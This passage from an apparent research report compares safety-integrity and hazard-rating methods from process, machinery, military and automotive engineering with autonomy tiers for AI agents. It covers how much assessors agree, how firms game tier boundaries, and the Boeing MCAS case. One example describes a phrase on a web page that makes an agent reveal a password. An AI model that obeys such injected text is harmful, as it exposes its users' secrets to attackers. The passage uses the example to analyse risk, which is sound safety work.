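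Practitioners are also cautious about how much protection they attribute to a person. Foord and colleagues allow a risk reduction of up to ten times for an alarm, provided that it is independent of the main control system and the operator has time to respond and can do something effective. A protection layer counts only if it can prevent the accident, works independently of the initiating event and the other layers, and can be audited. An approver who sees only an agent's own summary of a proposed change would struggle to meet the independence condition, because whatever misled the agent may also have distorted the summary.

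In a LOPA, an AI agent would often take the place of the sticking valve as the source of trouble, and the integrity level would apply to whatever guards against the agent's mistakes. The office database agent proposes four bad changes a year. If the company will tolerate one bad change getting through every ten years, it needs a 40-fold reduction. The engineer catches nineteen in twenty, which is a 20-fold reduction, so another safeguard has to halve the remaining risk. If the engineer's review received only a tenfold credit, the most an alarm response can receive, the other safeguard would have to cut the remaining risk to a quarter.

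Torres-Echeverria reports criticism that the figures used in the calculation can be educated guesses that give an illusion of accuracy, which lets companies choose convenient ones. Malm and colleagues note that analysts with different backgrounds typically reach different results. LOPA also ignores common causes of failure. If a single power cut would disable both the control loop and the alarm in the gas example, multiplying their failure probabilities would make the plant look safer than it is. Two AI monitors built on the same model could also fail together.

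### The military standard that grades software by autonomy

The closest precedent for autonomy tiers is the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E. It explicitly grades software by autonomy and uses the grade to determine how much safety work the developers must do.

The first edition of MIL-STD-882 dates from 1969. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of engineering standards, lists a September 2023 amendment called Change 1 as the current version. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a Pentagon briefing, describes the amendment as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm. It also reports that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but that a new edition, 882F, would go ahead only if the group recommended it and a higher body approved. The categories and matrix below come from the 2012 text.

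The Department of Defense generally assesses hazards by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, it combines severity with the software's degree of control instead, because it considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and past data can't supply it. Autonomy tiers for AI agents rest on much the same reasoning, but in the Department's method autonomy replaces only probability, and severity remains a separate factor.

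There are five software control categories:

1. **Autonomous:** the software controls hardware that could cause an accident, and there is no planned, safe way for anything or anyone to detect a problem and intervene.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** the software has control, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. This category also includes software that displays a warning on which an operator must act immediately.
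3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** the software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, and there are several independent safeguards against each hazard. Software that informs critical decisions can also belong here if it has similar safeguards.
4. **Influential:** the software gives operators safety-related information, but they don't need to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. **No safety impact:** the software neither controls anything that matters to safety nor supplies information that does.

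These categories measure autonomy in the sense of human supervision, but also what the software can control and what safeguards surround it. The office reminder agent would be in category 5 even though nobody checks its emails, because it has no influence over anything dangerous. A program that only displays warnings would be at Reavis's Level 0, since people take every action, but it could be in the second-highest military category if a missed warning would cause an accident.

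Engineers cross the category with the worst severity of the hazard. Catastrophic means a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. The financial thresholds for critical and marginal are $1 million and $100,000, and anything less is negligible. The resulting number is the **software criticality index**, and 1 is the strictest:

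| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

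Along the autonomous row, the index is 1, 1, 3 and 4 as severity decreases. Autonomous software that could kill somebody needs analysis down to its code, while autonomous software that could do $50,000 of damage needs only testing. Autonomous software with negligible consequences also needs less work than influential software with catastrophic ones, so ranking the two by autonomy would put them in the wrong order.

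Autonomy still makes a considerable difference when the potential harm is severe. Moving from influential to autonomous raises the requirement from index 3 to index 1 in the catastrophic column, but changes nothing in the negligible column. The matrix therefore supports stricter duties for autonomous systems that could do great damage, but gives little reason to impose them on those that couldn't.

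Stretching the military standard to cover the office agents shows how this works. A bad database change costs $500,000, which counts as marginal severity under the standard. With the engineer's approval and other independent safeguards, such as backups, the database agent could be in category 3 and need index 4 testing. With none of these safeguards, it would be in category 1 and need index 3 work. The reminder agent would be at index 5 in both cases.

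The Department of Defense warns that this matrix "is not an assessment of risk". The index sets the minimum work needed to assess the software's contribution to the risk, and the results feed into the main risk assessment. If a team leaves index 1 work unfinished, it must record the software's contribution as high. A manager then decides whether to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

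#### Applying the standard to machine learning

US Navy engineers have tried applying this standard to AI. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, argue that existing code analysis methods don't work on a trained model, and that testing every possible input would take too long even for small systems. If an AI function has autonomous control and could cause a catastrophe, completing the required work would therefore probably be impossible.

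They recommend reducing either the severity of the hazard or the software's control over it. For catastrophic hazards, they suggest aiming for control category 3, which lowers the index to 2. In their fictional test case, two robots deliver hazardous packages and use a neural network to recognise the recipient. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophe. Even without a better network, an independent identity check before the handover would reduce the network's control, and a harmless package would reduce the severity.

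This is a good argument for limiting autonomy when nobody can verify the software. But limiting autonomy doesn't remove the verification problem, because Index 2 still requires an analysis of the architecture and design. Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what that analysis would mean for a neural network that even its developer only partly understands.

### Where the comparison with AI agents is weak

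All these methods begin with a documented hazard. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain that safety engineers usually identify hazards, then assess and control their risks, and document the result. They criticise developers of advanced AI for relying too heavily on tests of a finished system. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash during testing. Autonomy tiers have a related weakness, since an assessor can assign one without identifying any hazards.

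The methods also need a function with clear boundaries, such as a light curtain stopping a press or a shutdown system closing a valve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that self-driving cars and chess engines are agents in a broad sense, but that agents built on language models differ because they are general-purpose. The same agent might edit a spreadsheet and then negotiate with a supplier, with different hazards in each job.

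Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the risk of general models is intractable to evaluate unless their operating conditions are defined, because they have too many possible applications. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving, a description of the conditions in which a system should behave properly. Assessors could then identify the hazards within those conditions and what might take the system outside them. Khlaaf would therefore adapt existing safety methods rather than abandon them, and recommends MIL-STD-882E as a base for AI risk frameworks.

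Engineers can estimate failure probabilities for valves and sensors by measuring how quickly many similar parts wear out. Khlaaf stresses that software failures are instead systematic, meaning that they come from the design and recur whenever the right conditions arise. If a certain phrase on a web page makes an agent reveal a password, an attacker who discovers the phrase can use it every day, which would make an estimate of one failure in ten years, based on ordinary use, worthless.

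Some harm doesn't involve a malfunction. ISO excludes a system's normal performance from the scope of its car standard, but an agent can work as its developer intended and still carry out a harmful request. Khlaaf argues that safety analysis has to include harm from what a system is meant to do as well as from its failures.

These problems are much smaller for an agent with a narrow job. A company could list the hazards of an agent that only resets passwords, such as letting in an impostor or locking out an employee, and rate the severity of each. Nobody could complete such a list for an agent with a web browser, a command line and open-ended instructions. Assessors could still grade its autonomy easily, but they would have no reliable severity rating to combine with that grade.

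## Do different assessors reach the same level?

Even for a machine with a short list of known hazards, an assessor has to judge how badly each hazard could hurt people and whether they could avoid it. If two competent assessors judge differently, the same machine gets two different levels. Functional safety is a good place to check how often this happens, because its assessors have detailed standards, long practice and hazards that are easy to picture. Assessors of AI agents have much less of all three.

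### One set of hazards, many assessors

Malm and colleagues ran a round robin, in which many people assess the same cases independently. Nineteen assessors, some of them small groups, rated nine failures of mobile machines such as bulldozers and loaders. Another 17 rated nine hazards around a factory robot. The assessors rated each case under two machinery standards, ISO 13849-1, which gives a performance level (PL), and IEC 62061, which gives a SIL. This produced 299 pairs of estimates.

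The assessors received ready-made descriptions of the hazards, and a spreadsheet calculated the levels. They only had to choose values for factors such as severity and avoidability, so any disagreement came from those choices.

The machine descriptions came from published standards that also suggest a level for each case. Here are the performance levels that assessors reached for three of them:

| Failure | No requirement | a | b | c | d | e | Suggested level |
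|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldozer loses all its brakes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0 | c |
| Loader loses its steering, with other vehicles about | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 2 | e |
| Boom of a raised work platform slowly sinks | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | c |

Most assessors put the bulldozer at the suggested level or one above it. For the sinking boom, they gave every possible answer between them, and only two of 18 chose the suggested one. The description included little more than the fact that the boom was moving slowly downwards, so each assessor had to imagine who was nearby and how quickly those people could move.

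Based on the published counts, there is about a one in three chance that two randomly chosen assessors of a randomly chosen machine case gave it the same performance level. There is a 39% chance that they were one level apart and a 28% chance that they were at least two levels apart.

The choice of standard mattered too. The two standards led to equivalent levels in 152 of the 299 pairs, or about half. The average levels were still almost identical because the differences cancelled out. After Malm and colleagues converted both to the SIL scale, the average was 1.63 under IEC 62061 and 1.64 under ISO 13849-1. Few combinations of factors lead to SIL 1 under IEC 62061, and none do when the severity is at its highest. PL c in ISO 13849-1 is equivalent to SIL 1, but of the 103 estimates at PL c, 68 came out at SIL 2 under IEC 62061 and 16 at no SIL.

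Assessors may also avoid the ends of a scale. For a tractor loader that brakes unexpectedly, the suggested answer was "no requirement", but 17 of 19 assessors chose c or d. For the loader that lost its steering, only two chose the suggested e. Malm and colleagues suspect that people avoid extreme answers when they have little information. The evidence is only suggestive, because the standard assumed the loader might be in traffic, which wasn't explicit in the description. If assessors do avoid extremes, it would matter for autonomy tiers, because the strictest duties apply at the top.

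Assessors can also agree without being accurate. On the tractor loader, those 17 assessors were within one level of each other but at least three levels from the suggested answer.

Clear descriptions seem to have helped assessors reach the suggested level. In the machine experiment, Malm and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how readable a description was and how many assessors matched the suggested level under ISO 13849-1. In the robot experiment the correlation was 0.69, and they found no such relationship for IEC 62061. Each experiment had only nine cases, and the more readable descriptions may have been of hazards that were easier to assess.

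Assessors disagreed less about severity than about how often people were exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. In one robot case, a technician is working under a conveyor when somebody closes the door and restarts the system. Written instructions tell technicians to padlock the door handle so that nobody can close the door. The two experts who set the reference answer gave this hazard PL a, but 16 of the 17 assessors chose c or d and one chose e, apparently because they had overlooked the padlock. Assessors who grade an AI agent's autonomy have to make similar judgements about precautions that depend on people following a procedure.

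### Similar tanks, very different numbers

LOPA replaces coarse choices with numbers. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a joint task group of industry and regulators recommended it as a more consistent way to set integrity levels for systems that stop fuel tanks overflowing. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of the studies that companies then submitted.

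The companies' estimates of how often a serious accident would happen without protection ranged from about 2 in 10 million a year to about 4 in 100 a year, a factor of roughly 180,000. Their final levels were much closer, with eleven studies ending at SIL 2, one at SIL 1 and three at no SIL.

The agreement on SIL 2 reflected caution as well as the estimated risk. The companies' own accident frequencies and targets required SIL 2 in only two of the 11 studies, SIL 1 in four, less than SIL 1 in four, and SIL 3 in one. Consultants did most of the studies and generally recommended high-integrity systems, which Chambers and colleagues thought sensible given the problems with the analyses.

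Some of the variation was legitimate because the sites differed. Most handled petrol, but others handled kerosene or ethanol. Fuel arrived by ship, by pipeline or, at one site, by rail. Four sites had a system that closed the inlet valve automatically, while 11 relied on operators to respond to alarms. The lowest accident frequency came from a site that received kerosene and ethanol by ship.

But Chambers and colleagues also found mistakes that had nothing to do with the sites:

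- Some analysts used low staffing to reduce the chance that anyone would be near the tank, and then used it again to reduce the chance that anyone would die.
- One study counted the monitoring of tank levels both as a possible cause of the accident and as a protection against it.
- Supposedly independent protections often appeared to share the same level sensor or controller.
- Many studies assumed that operators would miss one alarm in ten, a figure from a standard, without evidence from the site.

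Errors like these can easily change the assigned level. Suppose low staffing means there is a 10% chance that anyone is nearby. If the analyst also uses low staffing to justify a 10% chance of a death, the estimated risk falls a hundredfold instead of tenfold, a difference of one integrity level.

It is impossible to say how much of the 180,000-fold range came from mistakes, because Chambers and colleagues took the companies' information at face value and no two teams analysed the same tank. Human error dominated many of the estimates, and only one of the 15 studies tested how sensitive its result was to its inputs. A LOPA for an AI agent would have the same weakness if it relied on an unsupported figure for how often a reviewer catches mistakes.

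### Can explicit rules produce agreement?

If assessors disagree because the factors are vague, more precise definitions should help. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 12 car-safety practitioners from Europe and North America. Eight had taken part in international committee discussions about the car standard, ISO 26262.

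Khastgir and colleagues had three groups of four people rate two hazards of a driverless pod, a small vehicle with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. The pod might hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or it might brake when it shouldn't. Each group agreed on ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, which together gave an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The groups did four rounds of ratings, and the researchers reshuffled them after the first and third.

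For the last two rounds, the groups received written rules. The severity rating depended on what the pod hit and how fast both were moving. Hitting a nearly stationary pedestrian was rated S0 if the pod was travelling below 11 km/h, S1 at 11 to 16 km/h and S2 above that. Other rules based the controllability rating on braking power, distance, speed and the time left before a collision. The groups received no rules for exposure because Khastgir and colleagues expected everybody to choose the highest rating.

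| Round | Rules | Running into a person | Unintended braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 2 | No | Two groups at C, one at QM | Two groups at A, one at QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Still up to two levels apart | All groups at A |

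The groups were the same in rounds two and three, so the third round shows the effect of the rules most clearly. In that round, agreement on unintended braking got worse. For the collision, the widest gap shrank from three levels to two, but no two groups now agreed. The groups fully agreed on braking only in the last round, when most participants had already discussed the hazard three times. Since there was no comparison group without rules, practice may explain this agreement as well as the rules do. The groups also still differed on severity, although they reached the same final level.

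The experts filled gaps in the rules with their own assumptions. For example, the shortened version used in the workshop didn't distinguish a head-on collision from a side impact. Exposure ratings also varied widely, though Khastgir and colleagues had expected otherwise. They concluded that rules could improve reliability but needed to be more complete, with more context and worked examples.

Assessors who follow the same rules can also all reach the same wrong answer. One of the controllability rules rates a pod travelling below 11 km/h as harder to control than one travelling at 11 to 16 km/h, with the same distance band, time band and braking power. That seems backwards, but participants were told not to question whether the rules were valid. Khastgir and colleagues cite a 2016 review arguing that requiring a particular risk analysis method can make results more comparable without making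 them accurate.

Another remedy is calibration, which means adjusting a scale to suit a particular industry. Malm and colleagues tried this by redrawing the boundaries in the IEC 62061 scoring table and recalculating the results. The share of estimates at SIL 1 rose from 13% to 43%, close to the 42% at the equivalent level under ISO 13849-1. The two methods now produced similar proportions of each level, but the assessors' underlying choices had not changed, so they would still disagree about questions such as whether anyone could escape the sinking boom.

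Malm and colleagues also wondered whether assessors could start from a default level for each type of hazard and adjust it up or down, but they didn't test the idea. For AI agents, people would first have to agree on the defaults.

### Do assessors agree about AI agents?

No published study appears to have measured whether different assessors put the same agents in the same autonomy tier. The available evidence is about related judgements.

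The closest is the code-inspection method in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. Three researchers read the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, and rated five attributes on a three-level scale. The paper reports their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The overall figure was 0.64, with large differences between attributes:

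| Attribute | What distinguishes the levels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Whether agents interact in a fixed, limited or unlimited way | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Whether agents consult a person always, only about when to stop, or never | 0.65 |
| Environment | How far the application can reach into the computer and the internet | 0.60 |
| Observability | Whether there are dashboards for users, logs or neither | 0.47 |
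| Actions | Whether agents can only converse, use set tools or run any code | 0.30 |

Kappa was more than twice as high for human involvement as for actions, which gives some support to the claim that autonomy is easier to assess than other sources of danger. An AutoGen developer sets human involvement with a single parameter, whose values are "always", "terminate" and "never", so a rater can often look it up. Actions are harder to judge because developers add their own tools. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everything belongs to one class, and eight of the ten applications were in the top class for actions. But seven of the ten were in the top class for human involvement, so this imbalance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

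The result is far from a test of autonomy tiers. Three raters scored separate attributes of ten applications on one framework, without combining the scores into a tier. A score can also be misleading, since an agent may consult a person while its sub-agents work without human input. Assigning a single tier would require a way to compare an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools with one that seeks approval after every mouse click, and the paper leaves this open.

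Agreement is lower when people judge how much human involvement a task needs. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), AI experts rated what level of human involvement was feasible for work tasks. After extra reviews intended to keep the ratings for each task close together, their agreement was 0.511 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement.

In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and decided whether an agent should act, ask, request or refuse. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.437 for the four options and 0.543 for the simpler question of whether to act. One annotator would have let the agent act in 61 scenarios, and the other two in 73 and 76. Their confidence ratings did not indicate who was right, because one annotator gave the maximum rating of 5 to all but one scenario while another averaged 3.3.

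Recording which approval steps exist is easier than what these annotators had to do, but some schemes also require judgement. IMDA's framework, for example, separates agents that need approval for "significant" steps from agents that need it only for "critical" ones. Assessors who disagree about whether an agent should ask before acting could easily disagree about whether a step is significant or critical.

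### Classification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act provides more evidence about classifying AI, although it sorts systems mainly by intended purpose rather than autonomy. It prohibits some uses, classes others as high-risk, imposes only transparency duties on some, and classes the rest as low-risk.

Many systems are hard to assign to a risk level. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study of the draft law, classified 18% of its sample as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, while the other 40% were unclear. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

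appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* applied the final law to 628 German AI startups and could not classify 69 of them, or 11%. The samples and methods were different, so the lower figure doesn't show that classification had become easier. Some descriptions left out facts that would decide the matter. For instance, software that plans work shifts may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it uses employees' personal characteristics.

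In the startup study, five language models voted on each startup's risk class, and two human reviewers then checked the result. The models' choice matched the final class for 89.6% of the 559 startups that could be classified. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the reviewers saw the models' choice first and it became final unless one of them objected. The study doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other. Of the 58 corrections, 49 moved a startup from high-risk to low-risk, so most errors were at a boundary where legal duties change sharply.

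People who know a system well can also struggle to classify it. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 practitioners at a large industrial company classify their own AI systems with an online questionnaire. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. The term "safety component" caused trouble, partly because the AI Act and EU machinery law define it differently. In the observed sessions, several people considered how their system might be misused when answering questions about prohibited uses, although the questions concerned its intended use. Schnitzer and colleagues didn't measure agreement between assessors, because each person classified a different system.

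They also found that people struggled more with systems that had many functions or were still in development. Many general-purpose agents have both features.

Boundaries between the lower risk classes can also be unclear. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated classifier identified only 29% of the minimal-risk scenarios. The paper attributes this to the law, which describes prohibited and high-risk uses much more explicitly than limited-risk and minimal-risk ones, so the choice of keywords can change how a scenario is classified.

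The practitioners in Schnitzer and colleagues' study looked up definitions and worked examples more often than any other help, and the car experts had also asked for examples. The European Commission has since drafted guidance with examples of high-risk systems from various sectors, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Such examples should help most with systems that closely resemble them.

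### Is a one-level disagreement tolerable?

Safety engineers might reply that these disagreements don't matter very much. Malm and colleagues quote an ISO technical report which says that risk assessments "are not scientific exercises" and that people should focus on reducing risks rather than perfecting ratings. A good light curtain makes a press safer whether assessors chose PL d or PL e. Each SIL also covers a tenfold range of reliability, so assessors could reasonably assign a hazard near a boundary to either level.

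But a difference of one level can be expensive. Malm and colleagues asked people in the machinery business how much more it would cost to develop a SIL 1 control system into a SIL 2 one. Their answers varied widely but averaged about 80%. Setting the level too low saves this money but reduces safety.

Disagreements were also often larger than one level. The IEC 62061 results from the machine experiment suggest that using fewer levels doesn't solve this. That method has four possible outcomes, from no SIL to SIL 3, while the PL scale has six. Two randomly chosen assessors gave the same answer 44% of the time, compared with a third of the time on the PL scale. But they were at least two levels apart 27% of the time, almost as often as on the PL scale, probably partly because few results were SIL 1.

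Most autonomy schemes have between three and six levels, so a single step can make a large difference. Under the NCSC's three-way division, one step separates an agent that needs a person's approval for every action from one that acts entirely alone. Two assessors could easily disagree by that much about an agent if an engineer approves forty of its database changes in a minute.

How much a one-level error matters depends on what changes at the boundary. In Reavis's scheme, confusing Levels 1 and 2 creates some paperwork, but confusing Levels 4 and 5 could mean banning an acceptable agent or allowing an unacceptable one.

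One-level errors matter less when a regulator uses tiers to describe a whole industry, because ratings that are too high can offset ratings that are too low. But an individual company can still be given the wrong duties, and the errors won't offset each other if most assessors make the same mistake, as they may have with the tractor loader.

A round robin could measure these disagreements for AI agents, and it would take little time. Assessors typically needed about 40 minutes to rate all nine machine cases under both standards.

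## How are tier boundaries gamed?

Unlike the assessors in the round robin, a company that rates its own product usually gains from a low rating, because a lower level means less work.

The estimate that moving from SIL 1 to SIL 2 adds about 80% to the cost comes from Malm and colleagues' survey of 72 people, mostly at machinery and control-system companies in Finland, Sweden and Norway. The respondents expected turning a standard control system into a safety system to add more, about 120% on average. If these averages are right, the most expensive boundary to cross is the lowest one, between no safety requirement and some. Managers tended to give higher estimates than other staff for the move to SIL 2.

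Cost jumps at a boundary, but risk doesn't. A shutdown system that has to make an accident 99 times rarer needs SIL 1, and one that has to make it 101 times rarer needs SIL 2, although the hazards are almost the same. The people who would do the extra work often set the level, too. In the survey, 42% of respondents said that their company's designers assessed the risk, 49% said that its safety organisation did so with other experts, and only 25% said that it bought assessments from outside specialists. (They could choose more than one answer.)

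### Error, motivated judgement and gaming

An assessor can set a level too low through honest error, motivated judgement or deliberate gaming. The paperwork may look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

Honest errors should go in both directions, and assessors with no stake in the result should make them too. The fuel-tank analysts who counted low staffing twice probably did so by mistake, since most of the studies ended with a stricter system than their figures required.

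In motivated judgement, the assessor believes the answer but has checked unwelcome numbers more carefully than welcome ones. A single case can rarely show this. Better evidence would be a large set of assessments in which results cluster just below boundaries that are expensive to cross, or in which companies rate their own hazards lower than outsiders do.

Someone deliberately games a tier boundary when they choose a less strict tier despite knowing that a stricter one has better support, or when they design or describe a product mainly to keep it in the less strict tier. To show this, an investigator needs evidence of knowledge or purpose, such as an email, a test result that the company withheld, or a figure that changed after the first calculation put the product in an inconvenient tier.

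Lowering a level can also be legitimate. A company that adds a real safeguard to avoid SIL 2 is using the standard as intended. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, recall that some of LOPA's originators needed the method to resist early standards that set a minimum SIL with little regard for the safeguards a plant already had.

### Changing one number

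The gas-line example from earlier shows how little it takes. The shutdown system needed SIL 2, for a 200-fold reduction, on the assumption that somebody was nearby 20% of the time. Now suppose the analyst writes 5% instead and changes nothing else:

$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 5 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per year}, \qquad \frac{5 \times 10^{-5}}{1 \times 10^{-6}} = 50.$$

A 50-fold reduction falls in SIL 1. The plant hasn't changed. The analyst has only lowered an estimate from nearly five hours a day to just over one, and few reviewers would know which figure is right.

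Bridges and colleagues, writing as practitioners, describe analysts who see that the calculated accident frequency is too high and then "cook" the numbers by adding conditional modifiers, many of which may not apply. Some companies define severity by the size of a release, and their definition already accounts for the chance of ignition and of someone being present. Analysts there have sometimes applied those probabilities a second time.

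King (2015), in *LOPA*, considers "time at risk" the most abused factor. Suppose a chemical reaction takes eight hours, and losing the cooling is dangerous only during two of them. Dividing the risk by four is valid only if somebody confirms that the cooling works before those two hours start. Otherwise, the cooling could fail unnoticed earlier and still be broken when the dangerous period begins.

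In one real assessment, King found these modifiers:

- a time at risk of 0.0027, or about one day a year
- a 0.1 probability that the vessel would fail
- a 0.5 probability of ignition

Together, the three entries made the accident look more than 7,000 times rarer. A safety system credited with that reduction would be at safety integrity level (SIL) 3 and would face intense scrutiny, but here the reduction came from entries on a form. King suggests that a combined reduction of more than 100-fold should at least trigger a closer look.

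Teams can be just as generous in the credit they give human supervision. In another of King's cases, the team assumed operators would fail to respond to a temperature alarm one time in ten. The alarm manual told them to check some equipment but not to stop the heating, and it described the consequences of ignoring the alarm as small and commercial. The scenario could have killed up to 16 people, and the operators had only a few minutes to respond. King thought it more reasonable to assume the alarm would never help, which would raise the required risk reduction tenfold, or by one integrity level.

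King mostly blames poor training and badly designed forms, not dishonesty. Bridges and colleagues put more weight on incentives, and say that overly strict targets encourage misuse. Their example is nuclear power, where licence applicants had to show that a reactor would melt down no more than once in a million years. By their account, hundreds of studies all arrived at that figure, while the actual rate has been about six to nine meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years. The gap suggests the studies were far too optimistic. The matching results are weaker evidence of manipulation, because designers who stop adding safeguards when they reach a target will also end up close to it.

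Bridges and colleagues also say that industry has tended to overestimate risk and has bought safety systems it didn't need. They add that any input to the calculation is usually uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Changing 20% to 5% is well within that range, so an inspector who suspected gaming could not prove it from the number alone.

Fixed values leave less room for this. Bridges and colleagues use 0.5 for an area that people occupy for less than eight hours a day and 0.1 for less than an hour. The gas-line analyst would have to use 0.5, which gives a 500-fold reduction and SIL 2. The estimate is cruder, but nobody can choose 0.05. Bridges and colleagues would prefer analysts to avoid such modifiers altogether.

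### Splitting a requirement

Companies can meet a strict requirement with two less dependable safeguards. If each fails one time in 20, and the failures are independent, both fail only one time in 400. Two SIL 1 systems can therefore provide the 200-fold reduction in the gas example. ISO's car standard formally allows two sufficiently independent ASIL B components to meet an ASIL D requirement.

The misuse is to count safeguards as independent when they share parts. Bridges and colleagues describe organisations that take one safety system, with two sensors, one controller and two valves, and model it as two separate systems with a sensor and a valve each. This raises the calculated reliability of the protection. But if the shared controller fails one time in 100, the pair can't reduce the risk more than 100-fold, however good the other parts are. Similarly, King found a team that counted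 two emergency cooling systems as separate protections against a runaway reaction, although both relied on the same temperature sensors.

These cases could be errors or gaming. To catch either, an assessor has to trace each safeguard from the sensor that detects the problem to the valve that stops it, and count any shared component only once.

### Boeing's flight-control software

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air. False readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

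Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". AirInsight, quoting Indonesia's investigation of the first crash, says this rating exempted Boeing from two detailed failure analyses. Because of the rating, Boeing also did not use a simulator to test either the largest movement MCAS could command or repeated activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

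The rating depended on a judgement about human supervision. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within four seconds and have plenty of time to regain control (Insurance Journal, 2020). The NTSB, the US accident investigator, traced this assumption to guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. An international panel of regulators later found no studies to support that guidance.

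Boeing had evidence against it, however. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed the history from internal documents. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot dealt with the failure in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether to rate the failure as hazardous or to "step up to catastrophic", since some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second result. Committee staff found no sign that anyone had given the result to the FAA, and Boeing could find no record of sharing the documents.

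Boeing also changed the software after first assessing it. In March 2016 it let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Indonesian investigators, quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), concluded that this was much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified.

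Accounts differ on whether Boeing reassessed the hazard. The Daily Herald's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that Boeing made a key safety assessment before it redesigned MCAS and did not repeat it. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that a revised hazard assessment in 2016 did consider pilots who took more than ten seconds to respond. The two articles may be describing different documents. Either way, the plans Boeing filed with the FAA did not describe MCAS's wider speed range.

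The clearest evidence of intent is how Boeing described MCAS. In 2013 a group of employees worried that if they emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to call it MCAS internally and present it externally as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA agreed. The description was technically accurate, because MCAS is part of Speed Trim, but it drew attention away from what was different.

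Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new, and that FAA staff had watched the more powerful version in test flights. Its engineers and pilots had considered repeated activations and concluded that crews could manage them with familiar techniques.

After the first crash, the FAA's own draft review found gaps in the information the agency had received but no breach of the rules. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the Transportation Department's Inspector General similarly found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments. In a statement reproduced in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, two senior Republicans on the House committee also said that the FAA had followed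 its process, but that the assumptions behind its decisions needed re-evaluation.

The committee's Democratic staff thought it "difficult to know" whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone when it removed MCAS from pilot manuals and did not share the test result. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. That case was about pilot training. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022.

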